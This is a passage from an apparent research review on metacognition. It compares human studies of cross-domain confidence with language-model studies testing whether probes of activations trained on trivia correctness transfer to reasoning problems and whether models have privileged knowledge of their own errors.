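Other studies have found no correlation. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Morales, Lau and Fleming, 2018) compared memory for words and shapes with judgements of their brightness, and found a correlation of −0.08 between people's metacognitive efficiency on the two. Sachdeva and Gilbert describe an earlier experiment in which people's sensitivity on one visual task correlated with their sensitivity on another, but not with any measure from a memory task. A meta-analysis by Rouault and colleagues found a positive correlation between different perceptual tasks but none between perception and memory, according to the summary in *Metacognitive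 Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source* (Arbuzova, Maurer and Filevich, 2022).

There are good reasons not to take these null results at face value. One is noise in each person's score. Someone who gets 30 of 40 questions right supplies only ten errors, and with so few, an AUROC whose true value is 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.09. It could easily come out at 0.55 or 0.85, and the real differences between people may be no bigger than that. Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero:

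$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of the variation in each that is real. If both were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.41 would look like 0.12, which is the drop in the last row of the table.

Morales and colleagues also had a small sample of 24 people. Even with perfectly reliable scores, a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about three times in ten. Their joint model estimated the correlation to be between −0.36 and 0.83. This range includes both zero and the 0.28 that the larger study found for word pairs and dots, so the two results don't conflict.

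Tasks may also differ in form. Many studies tested memory by asking whether a word was on a list, and perception by asking people to choose between two pictures. People may be better at judging their "yes" answers than their "no" answers, which would affect the memory score but not the perception score. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* avoided this difference by using a choice between two options in both tasks. With 100 people and 120 questions per task, it found a correlation of 0.31 between how well people judged their short-term memory and how well they judged their vision.

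Correlations can also come out too high, partly because people who do well on one task tend to do well on the other. Rahnev also found that a person's score varied a good deal from one occasion to the next on most of the 17 measures he tested, so an experiment that runs all its tasks in one sitting might partly measure who was alert that day.

The evidence favours a modest correlation over none, at least between memory and perception. There is much less evidence about reasoning because, apart from the sums, none of these studies of individual differences included anything like a reasoning task. Morales and colleagues compared vision with memory, and Arbuzova and colleagues tested both along with a virtual ball-throwing game. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to test whether there is a general ability, covers vision, memory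 and general knowledge.

Arbuzova and colleagues tested whether people have one ability for monitoring information from the senses and another for monitoring what the brain produces itself, such as memories and commands to the muscles. If so, reasoning would presumably belong with memory, and one could have predicted a link between the two without testing it. Forty people completed at least 180 trials of each task, and the researchers expected throwing to fall between vision and memory. According to the paper's title, the domains did not follow this pattern.

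### Shared signals without a shared ability

Besides correlating scores, Morales and colleagues scanned people's brains and trained decoders, which are classifiers that predict something from a pattern of brain activity, much as a probe does from a model's activations. They trained a decoder to tell high confidence from low confidence on one task, either memory or visual, and then tested it on the other. This method checks for a shared signal within each person, so it doesn't depend on differences between people.

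Decoders trained on one task did work on the other in two regions along the midline of the brain, one towards the front (the dorsal anterior cingulate and the area next to it) and one towards the back (the precuneus). In a third region, near the front of the right hemisphere, decoders were right 62% of the time when trained and tested on the same task (chance is 50%), but did no better than chance on the other task. So the same people seem to have both a general confidence signal and a more specific one, even though their efficiency on one task did not predict their efficiency on the other.

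The experiment also shows how easily such a test can mislead. In the two regions where decoders trained on one task worked on the other, decoders trained and tested on the same task did not reliably beat chance. A signal would normally be at least as easy to find within a task as across tasks, so the likely explanation is a shortage of data. Each within-task decoder had only four training patterns, while each cross-task decoder had six.

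The decoders had learned to predict confidence, which is not necessarily the same as predicting correctness. The team therefore tested whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones on trials where people had given no confidence rating. The decoders succeeded in the front midline region, though that result was not corrected for the number of regions tested, and failed in the precuneus. A signal can therefore track confidence across tasks without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

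*Thinking about thinking* (Vaccaro and Fleming, 2018) combined 47 imaging studies with a total of 2,215 participants and found a similar mixture. A network that included the midline and sides of the frontal lobes tracked confidence in both memory and decision tasks. Part of the right frontal lobe was more involved in judging decisions, and an area near the hippocampus was more involved in judging memory. The decisions were mostly about what people saw or which option they valued more, so these studies don't cover reasoning either. Vaccaro and Fleming also point out that a correlation in behaviour need not come from a shared mechanism, because correlated abilities can depend on different parts of the brain.

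A later review, *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory* (Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, 2023), found no evidence for a strong form of domain generality, in which roughly the same system would judge every kind of task. Partial overlap remains the best description of what psychologists have found.

### Cues that could serve both judgements

Partial overlap makes sense if people judge themselves from cues rather than by inspecting the memory or the reasoning itself. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) tested this for memory. According to Koriat's accessibility model, people who cannot recall an answer judge whether they know it by how much partial information comes to mind, whether or not it is right. Koriat sorted general knowledge questions by how often they brought some answer to mind and how often such answers were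 correct. People felt more strongly that they knew the answer when a question readily brought answers to mind, regardless of whether they could later recognise the right one. How well this feeling predicted recognition varied greatly with how often the answers that came to mind were correct.

Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson later extended this approach to reasoning, in a theory they call meta-reasoning. They propose that people monitor a problem from start to finish, judging whether it is solvable, whether the first answer that occurs to them feels right, and how confident they are in their final answer. People base these judgments on cues such as how familiar the problem looks and how easily an answer comes. Ease is often a good guide, but it can mislead. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, but "ten cents"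 comes to mind so easily that it feels right.

Koriat's later self-consistency theory describes a cue for confidence that could work for both memory and reasoning. When people choose between two answers, several considerations come to mind, one after another. People choose the answer that most of these considerations favour, and they are more confident when the majority is larger. Six considerations against one would make a person surer than four against three. The same rule applies whether the considerations are memories or arguments. It also explains confident mistakes. Someone asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia may think of Sydney's size, fame and opera house, and be very sure of the wrong answer.

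Even if people, or models, used the same cue for recall and inference, they could be much better at judging one than the other. Suppose the cue is how strongly the considerations that come to mind agree, and that agreement is strong on half of the questions of each kind and weak on the rest. On trivia, people are right 90% of the time when agreement is strong and 50% when it is weak. On reasoning problems, where a tempting wrong approach may mislead them, the figures are 60% and 50%. Confidence based on agreement then has an AUROC of 0.74 for trivia but only 0.55 for reasoning, because strong agreement leads to the right answer less often on reasoning problems.

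A close counterpart to this cue in language models is how often a model gives the same answer when researchers ask it the same question many times. Steyvers and colleagues built their training targets from these counts. The theory suggests that a model trained on such targets could learn to judge its confidence on any kind of question, but that this confidence would mislead wherever the model is consistently wrong.

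### From people to models

A correlation across people and the transfer of a signal within one system don't imply each other. If everyone's AUROC were exactly 0.20 lower for inference than for recall, the correlation across people would be 1, even though everyone judged their inferences much less well than their recall. If everyone instead used one signal for both judgements, and used it equally well, people's scores would differ only by noise and the correlation would be near zero.

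Researchers could repeat the human studies with models as participants, testing whether those that judge their recall well also judge their inference well. But twenty models would give as little statistical power as 24 people, and models that share training data or a design are not independent cases. More capable models might also do better on both judgements because they answer more questions correctly. However, models can answer far more questions than people can. With 4,000 questions instead of 40, and the same share of errors, the standard error of 0.09 above would fall to 0.009. Noise in individual scores, a problem in the human research for decades, need not be a serious one here.

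The decoder experiment is a better guide to testing a model, because researchers can run the same kind of test by training a probe on recall and testing it on inference. They can also train the probe on correctness itself, which avoids confusing correctness with confidence, and use thousands of examples, whereas Morales and colleagues had six.

Correlations in humans are even weaker evidence about whether training carries over. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* takes its results as support for the idea that training self-monitoring in one domain can improve it in another. This may be right, but only a training experiment can show it, because two abilities can be correlated even when training one does little for the other, as with arm and leg strength.

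Metcalfe and Wiebe's result suggests a prediction for models. If a model judges a routine problem partly by recognising a type it has learned to solve, a signal learned from recall should work better on textbook exercises than on problems that need an unfamiliar idea. A test set that mixed the two could show moderate transfer overall even if the signal transferred fairly well to the textbook exercises and not at all to the other problems.

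## Do internal signals that predict recall also predict success at reasoning?

In an early test of this in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They had a model answer each question 30 times, then added the question to the training data once per answer, labeled "know" if the answer was right and "don't know" if it was wrong. They gave the model an extra output that turns the activations at the last token of a question into a probability, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

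They trained one version of their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, on TriviaQA alone. They trained another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the missing last word of a story passage. Neither version trained on GSM8K, the collection of school word problems that includes the one about Natalia's clips.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
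|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always stating 50% gives 0.25.

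The model trained on trivia was very good at separating arithmetic questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but only modestly good at this on code and word problems. Its calibration on new tasks was often poor, mostly because it was underconfident. It ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions but still had a worse Brier score on arithmetic. On LAMBADA its probabilities were so low that always predicting 50% would have scored better. Its Brier score on GSM8K looks respectable only because it failed most of the problems and usually gave them a low P(IK). Training on the other three tasks instead made the model overconfident on GSM8K.

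Adding three tasks to the trivia training raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.62 to 0.75, although none of the three contained word problems. The model could therefore learn more about its chances of solving word problems than trivia had taught it. But the difficult cases did not stand out for requiring reasoning. The largest gap between the two versions was on LAMBADA, which asks for a single word that usually appears earlier in the passage.

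Kadavath and colleagues also gave the model partial solutions to the word problems as hints. P(IK) generally rose as the hint got longer, though less consistently in the version trained only on trivia. In the version trained on four tasks, hints that led to a wrong answer raised P(IK) less than good hints did, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it. P(IK) is therefore sensitive to how much of the work remains. This test is fairly easy, because a complete hint contains the answer and the model only has to detect it.

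Because the training changed the whole model, a good score afterward may come from a signal that was already there or from one that the training created. To find out what the model already represents, researchers have to keep its weights unchanged.

### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed a probe from trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five other datasets: the countries of cities, the birth years of notable people, Olympic gold medals, arithmetic and GSM8K. The probe is the direction from a model's average activation on questions it gets wrong to its average on those it gets right. For each of six models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, they used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the best layer and other trivia questions to compute the direction.

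The trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.68–0.88 on cities and people and 0.78–0.86 on arithmetic, but only 0.50–0.60 on GSM8K. A few thousand trivia questions were enough for nearly the full effect, and the AUROC on GSM8K stayed low regardless of the number of questions.

Whether this shows a failure of transfer depends on how well a direction trained on GSM8K itself does. The study reports how often a yes-or-no classifier based on each direction was right. For directions trained on GSM8K, this was 65–67%. (The figure must give equal weight to right and wrong answers, because someone who always predicted failure would otherwise be right 89% of the time for the weakest model.) One can estimate an AUROC from it. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve of the same width, and let *d* be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. With the cut-off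 halfway between the centres,

$$d=\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})=2\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For trivia, where both figures are available, this conversion gives the published AUROC to within 0.005 for all six models. For GSM8K it gives 0.71–0.73. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, put the GSM8K result of the same study at roughly 0.6–0.7, so the estimate may be slightly high.

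The same conversion shows how much of the separation between right and wrong answers remains when the direction is trained on trivia. The last column below gives the ratio of *d* for the trivia direction to *d* for a direction trained on the test set itself, averaged over the six models.

| Test set | AUROC, trivia direction | AUROC, own direction (estimated) | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
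| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.79–0.89 | 93% |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.70–0.88 | 87% |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.69–0.86 | 65% |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.91–0.99 | 54% |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.71–0.73 | 25% |

So the activations contain a signal about word problems, but the trivia direction captures little of it. These percentages are rough, but the differences between them are large.

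### Is mathematics the dividing line?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a direction inside a model, learned from questions about Hindu scriptures and baseball, predicted whether the model would get sums right, and did so better than for questions about Olympic medals. This doesn't fit well with their suggestion that "factual correctness" and "arithmetic correctness" may be separate directions. The wording of the trivia questions can't explain the result, because a classifier trained on text embeddings of the same questions (lists of numbers, from a separate model, that represent what a text is about) scored only 0.34–0.53 on arithmetic.

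We also can't say that the direction works for recall and fails for inference. A model may have stored the answer to "What is 5 plus 2?", but it surely has to work out the answers to most questions like "What is 531 times 955?".

Still, the high AUROC for arithmetic makes the transfer look better than it was. Arithmetic questions vary widely in difficulty, so a crude signal can get a good score. Suppose two thirds of the questions are additions and subtractions, which a model gets right 98% of the time, and the rest are multiplications, which it gets right 40% of the time. A classifier that used only whether a question was a multiplication would have an AUROC of 0.88. Success on word problems is harder to predict, even with a direction trained on them. If a direction keeps 40% of the separation between right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.99 falls to 0.82 and one of 0.73 falls to 0.60.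 These are close to the results for arithmetic and word problems.

This accounts for the whole contrast in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the trivia direction kept about 45% of the separation for each of medals, arithmetic and word problems. In Llama 3.3 70B, it kept 67% for medals, 44% for arithmetic and none for word problems. On average, the loss grows steadily from cities to word problems, with no sharp break where recall ends. The medal questions, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe as requiring several hops, fall in the middle.

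A system that uses a cut-off would have done worse than the AUROCs suggest. With the cut-off set on trivia, the classifier was right on 50% of the word problems, which is chance, because it put nearly all of them on the same side. This also happened with facts. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked the city questions well (AUROC 0.84), but the classifier was right only 50% of the time. The activations for a new kind of question can all shift together along the direction, which preserves their order but makes the old cut-off useless.

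### What the word problems measured

The models got only 10.7–44.3% of the GSM8K problems right, which is very low for models of this size. Their scores were low because the prompt included three examples whose answers were just a final number in a box, which led the models to answer immediately. The team prompted all six models this way, including DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, which is a reasoning model. By comparison, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, got 81% right on a mixture of GSM8K and harder competition problems.

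Low accuracy does not in itself explain the low AUROC. GSM8K has about 8,000 problems, so even the weakest model gave more than 800 right answers, and the scores varied by only about 0.02 between the five parts of the data. A limitation of the test is that people rarely ask a model to solve word problems without letting it write anything down first.

Kadavath and colleagues did let their model write out its reasoning on GSM8K, and computed P(IK) before it started. After training on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.62, only slightly above the range for the six models that had to answer immediately. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but writing out the steps evidently doesn't make a signal trained on trivia a good predictor of success on math problems.

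The trivia direction's performance on GSM8K depends on the layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the layer using trivia questions, which for Llama 3.3 70B meant layer 76 of 80. The direction's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.50 at that layer but 0.63 at layer 32. With the best layer for each model, the range across models rises to 0.55–0.68. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the best layers are chosen using the GSM8K results. In Ministral 8B, the best layer was 2 of 36, where the model has hardly begun to process the question, so the direction there probably reflects something simple, like the length of the problem.

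Question length is a good guide to success in mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict success on mathematical problems from activations just before the model started its answer. The probes' AUROCs were 0.64–0.85, which confirms that models have a usable signal about inference before they answer. But the number of words in the question gave an AUROC of 0.61–0.73 by itself for the Qwen models, and for one of them it predicted success better than the linear probe did. Directions trained on GSM8K have an estimated AUROC of 0.71–0.73, which is no higher, so length may account for a good part of the signal that the trivia direction misses.

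This would explain the failure. Longer word problems usually take more steps, but the length of a trivia question is a poor indicator of whether the model has stored the fact. Training a probe on trivia therefore wouldn't teach it to use a cue about the number of steps, even if the model represents that cue clearly.

A linear probe also does worse as models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-20B did. With more reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same activations still reached 0.76, so the activations still contained much of the predictive information, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

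### Probes that read the answer

Other researchers have trained probes on activations from the answer instead of the question. These probes make retrospective judgements, which tend to be easier, but they have met the same obstacle. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran what was then the broadest test, with four models and ten datasets. They found that probes work best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

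When trained separately for each task, the study's probes did about equally well on facts and mathematics. At the end of the question, the AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct was 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on a set of mathematical problems, and for Llama 3 8B Instruct it was 0.77 and 0.72. At the answer, the AUROC was higher for mathematics than for TriviaQA (0.92 against 0.85 for Mistral, and 0.95 against 0.83 for Llama). The study did not match the tasks for accuracy, so small differences mean little. But these results give no sign that the models hold less information about whether their mathematics is right than about whether their facts are.

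Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most of the scores were above 0.5, which is some evidence of a general signal, but part of that excess comes from how they scored the probes. They counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, on the grounds that a reversed signal is still a signal, so even a useless probe tends to score slightly above chance.

Orgad and colleagues also compared each transferred probe with a method that needs no probe: using the probability of the least likely token in the answer. The probes rarely did better, and when they did, it was mainly between tasks that call for similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. They could not explain one exception: transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics was better in one direction than in the other.

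Their conclusion applies to signals beyond output probability, but output probability itself worked for both kinds of question. The probability of the least likely token had an AUROC of 0.75 for trivia and 0.71 for mathematics in Mistral, and 0.79 and 0.89 in Llama. This is some evidence that one signal can serve both judgements, at least once the model has answered.

Later work makes it less clear how far one can rely on output probability. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reverses the usual test by training on reasoning benchmarks and testing on factual ones as well. On average, the model's own probabilities were the weakest guide to correctness on the reasoning benchmarks, but they did better than the trained methods on the factual ones. The format of the tests may explain this difference better than their factual content does. In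 one of the factual sets, each wrong option is a fluent text with a single fact changed, so the true option is nearly always the more probable one. The probabilities also worked well on HellaSwag, which the study classes as a reasoning benchmark but where the task is again to choose the best continuation of a text.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied why probes fail to transfer. They trained linear probes on seven datasets, at the end of the answer. Probes for three sets of general factual questions worked on one another's datasets, while probes for two sets of mathematical word problems did not work outside mathematics. Probes that pointed in similar directions tended to transfer well, but most pairs were close to perpendicular.

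They present this geometry as the cause of the failures, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The correlation between the similarity of two probes and their transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. Two perpendicular probes can in principle both work on the same task, because a model may represent success redundantly and each probe may pick up a different part of that representation.

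Training on several tasks did not produce a general probe. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, got better results on GSM8K by training on more tasks, but they trained the whole model, and their tasks included arithmetic, which GSM8K's word problems require.

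When the seventh dataset was included in training, a single probe did almost as well on all seven as the specialised probes did. Adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well, so a probe can succeed on both trivia and mathematics by combining two unrelated signals, without detecting a universal one.

### Probes that fail on other facts

Probes often fail to transfer even between factual tasks, so the need for reasoning may not explain why a trivia probe fails on word problems. In the study by Azizian and colleagues, the probe for a set of biology questions was as isolated as the mathematics probes, though the biology questions depend largely on stored knowledge.

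In a more extreme case, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. Across eight models, the AUROC was 0.39–0.66. On a fourth set, HaluEval, it was 0.18–0.47, so the probes tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, which shows that the models did have an internal signal separating right from wrong answers on that set.

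*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared the directions for three multiple-choice tests, covering school science, school biology and common misconceptions. It measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In five models, no pair exceeded 0.31 and most were below 0.17. These values are low, but higher than for two random directions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in a space of 2,000 dimensions. The signals for different tasks may share a component, but one too weak for a probe trained on one task to be much use on another.

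A probe's failure to transfer from trivia to reasoning means little unless we know how well the same probe transfers from trivia to other kinds of facts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide this comparison, which is the main reason to take their result seriously. The direction they found using trivia questions kept most of its ability to separate correct from incorrect answers on questions about cities and birth years, but lost most of it on word problems.

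The type of probe may also limit transfer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on other factual sets. In Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network found information that carried over to new questions and that a single direction missed. The study then retrained the network on activations reduced from 2,304 dimensions to various smaller sizes. Transfer to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, survived with 256 dimensions, dropped sharply below that and was gone at 16, although performance on trivia held up much better. The information that transfers may therefore be spread over many weak directions, and a difference of averages finds only one. None of these studies trained such a network on trivia and then tested it on word problems, so it might still recover part of the missing 75%.

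A probe trained on trivia could also fail on GSM8K because the questions look different, whether or not they require reasoning. GSM8K problems are word problems that are longer than trivia questions and require a boxed number as the answer. Azizian and colleagues found that activations form separate clusters for different datasets, and that the difference between right and wrong answers is small compared with the distance between clusters. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns that when a study takes each type of reasoning from a different benchmark, a probe can seem to distinguish the types of reasoning when it has only learned to tell the benchmarks apart.

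Inference questions that look like trivia would help separate the two, and Orgad and colleagues included some in their tests, from the HotpotQA dataset. HotpotQA consists of short factual questions written so that the answer depends on combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, so many of them require inference by the definition used here. Orgad and colleagues class it with TriviaQA as a test of factual retrieval, and *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also treats it as a memory test when the model doesn't see the articles. HotpotQA was among the datasets where transfer succeeded, even after allowing for output probability.

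This is the best evidence so far that a signal learned from recall can work for inference, but it is not very strong. The probes use the answer, so they don't show whether the model could have predicted its success before answering. The model may also have seen some of the answers in training. Still, the result suggests that a probe trained on trivia works better on a short chain of facts in a familiar format than on a word problem.

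## Is the signal self-knowledge or a sense of which questions are hard?

A probe can predict a model's success without detecting anything specific to that model. Some questions, such as the birth year of an obscure politician or a long olympiad problem, are hard for nearly every model, and a probe that detects this general difficulty will predict any model's success well. Metcalfe and Wiebe's ranking of problems by general difficulty predicted students' success in the same way.

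Privileged self-knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that another model reading the same question cannot supply. Researchers test for it by comparing two predictors of the model's correctness, one based on the model itself and one based on another model. If the second predictor does just as well, the model's apparent self-knowledge may be only a sense of which questions are hard.

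A sense of which questions are hard can still help someone decide which answers to check, but it makes transfer harder to interpret. If a probe trained on trivia also works on mathematics, it may have found a state of the model that matters for both, or only a cue, such as unusual wording, that marks hard questions of both kinds.

### What an outsider can predict

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained two small neural networks to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. One used Llama's own activations from before it answered. The other used only the output of Sentence-BERT, a text encoder that turns the question into a list of numbers. Sentence-BERT is about 350 times smaller than Llama and stores very few facts. The table gives each network's AUROC.

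| Questions | Text encoder | Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (simple facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, tested on new subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka (trivia of several types) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, without yes/no and number questions | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, without comparison questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |

On the three original sets, the encoder's predictions beat chance by roughly 60–85% as much as predictions from Llama's activations did. The encoder could do this by recognising the kind of question, since Llama got 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions right but only 40% of those that asked for a number. Faulty answer keys also made failures easier to predict. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" gets no credit, and a predictor can learn to expect failure on any question about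 someone's field.

When Seo and colleagues removed some of these shortcuts, both predictors got worse, but the encoder worsened more. Llama's activations therefore contain information that the encoder doesn't capture. This information need not be privileged, because the encoder is too small to have learned which names are famous, and a larger outside model might have learned this.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's predictions about itself with those of an equally capable model. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were each fine-tuned to predict, from the question alone, whether each of the two models would answer correctly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. These two figures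 mean little, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

The AUROCs are more informative. On Qwen's answers, Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama 0.732. On Llama's answers, Llama scored 0.747 and Qwen 0.753. Since Qwen is the better judge overall, a fair comparison averages over both models. The average is 0.755 when the models judge their own answers and 0.743 when they judge each other's. In two pairs of smaller models, self-judgment leads by 0.009 and 0.005. With about 3,500 test questions, leads this small could be due to chance. The results are consistent with a slight private signal but not with a large one.

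Without fine-tuning, even this slight lead disappears. When five small models judged one another, Qwen 3 8B was the best judge of all five, and it judged itself less well than it judged any of the others.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one model, built on Qwen 3 8B, on the past results of eight models. It read each answer as well as the question, and its AUROC averaged 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on a single model's results. It was better at judging Qwen 3 8B's answers (0.867) than a copy of Qwen 3 8B trained only on its own answers (0.835). After training on MMLU, it distinguished right from wrong answers on TriviaQA as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did (0.896 against 0.895), though its calibration was much worse. Skill at judging answers can therefore carry over to a new set of questions without any privileged self-knowledge.

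### Signs of retrieval

A model's activations could show whether it is retrieving something about the subject, which the question alone cannot show. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. This error comes from recall, unlike a guess about someone the model knows nothing about.

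To separate these errors, the team kept the model from using the name when it produced the answer, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the team counted the error as associated with the name. They counted all other errors, which are roughly the blind guesses, as unassociated.

In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the last token before the answer separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. Using the probability of the answer instead gave 0.86 and 0.49. So the model's internal state when it wrongly retrieves "Chicago" is similar to its state when it retrieves a correct fact.

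Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because the team sorted the errors by something that happens inside the model. The difference still matters in practice, since associated errors made up about 16% of Llama's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the best-known subjects. Training Llama to refuse also worked less well for associated errors. After training on questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with 33% when the training and the new questions involved associated errors.

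The subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, nearly as well as the probe. A well-read outsider would also know which subjects are popular, so a good part of what looks like awareness of retrieval may be knowledge of who is famous.

The study covers only single facts. If its finding also holds for inference, a signal of successful retrieval would help even less there, because a model can retrieve every fact it needs and still combine them wrongly.

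### Testing models where they disagree

A probe on one model's activations can predict another model's success because the two models tend to get the same questions right, and this can hide the second model's privileged self-knowledge. Suppose that Llama and Gemma each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and that on 80% of the questions both are right or both are wrong. Suppose also that each model's activations show perfectly whether that model will answer correctly, and nothing else. A probe on Gemma's activations then predicts Llama's success with an AUROC of 0.8, although those activations contain nothing specific to Llama. If Llama's own signal were noisy, with an AUROC of 0.8, the two probes would tie, wrongly suggesting that Llama had no private signal.

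*Masked by Consensus* tests for this by training probes to predict whether Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B will answer correctly on five datasets. For each model, it compares a probe trained on the model's own activations with probes trained on the other two models' activations and on the output of a text-embedding model. All the probes use representations of the question alone. On the full datasets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations had a small advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' success.

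The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe on Gemma trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict Llama's success by reversing Gemma's own signal.

On these questions, each model's own activations did better than the outsiders' in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three datasets). Each difference was statistically significant, but on average the models' own activations closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outsider and a perfect score. They had no advantage in mathematics. The researchers later added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, both as a model to judge and as an outsider. The table shows the AUROC of each model's own probe minus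 that of the best outsider, using the best layer. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.056* | +0.081* | +0.035* | +0.005 | −0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.065* | +0.030* | +0.042* | −0.007 | −0.090 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.033 | +0.039* | +0.031* | +0.011 | −0.096 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.005 | +0.012 | +0.045* | +0.001 | +0.015 |

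MATH consists of competition problems, and GSM1K is a newer set of about 1,000 school word problems in the style of GSM8K.

The results by layer fit the idea that the private signal comes from memory. On factual questions, the advantage was about zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, and grew from there. On MATH it stayed near zero throughout, and on GSM1K it was negative in most layers.

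The private signal is weak, though. Based on calculations from the published figures, a model's own probe had an AUROC of only 0.53–0.61 at the best layer on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, compared with about 0.75–0.81 on the full datasets. General difficulty is little help in predicting which model will be right on those questions, so most of a probe's usual success seems to come from information that the models share.

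The test also puts probes that read another model's activations at a disadvantage. When only one of Llama and Gemma answers correctly, any information in Gemma's activations about its own success predicts the wrong result for Llama. In the example above, Gemma's probe would fall from 0.8 to 0. A gap on these questions is good evidence that private signals exist, but it exaggerates how much they help on ordinary questions, where the models' own probes had no consistent advantage.

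### How firm is the contrast with mathematics?

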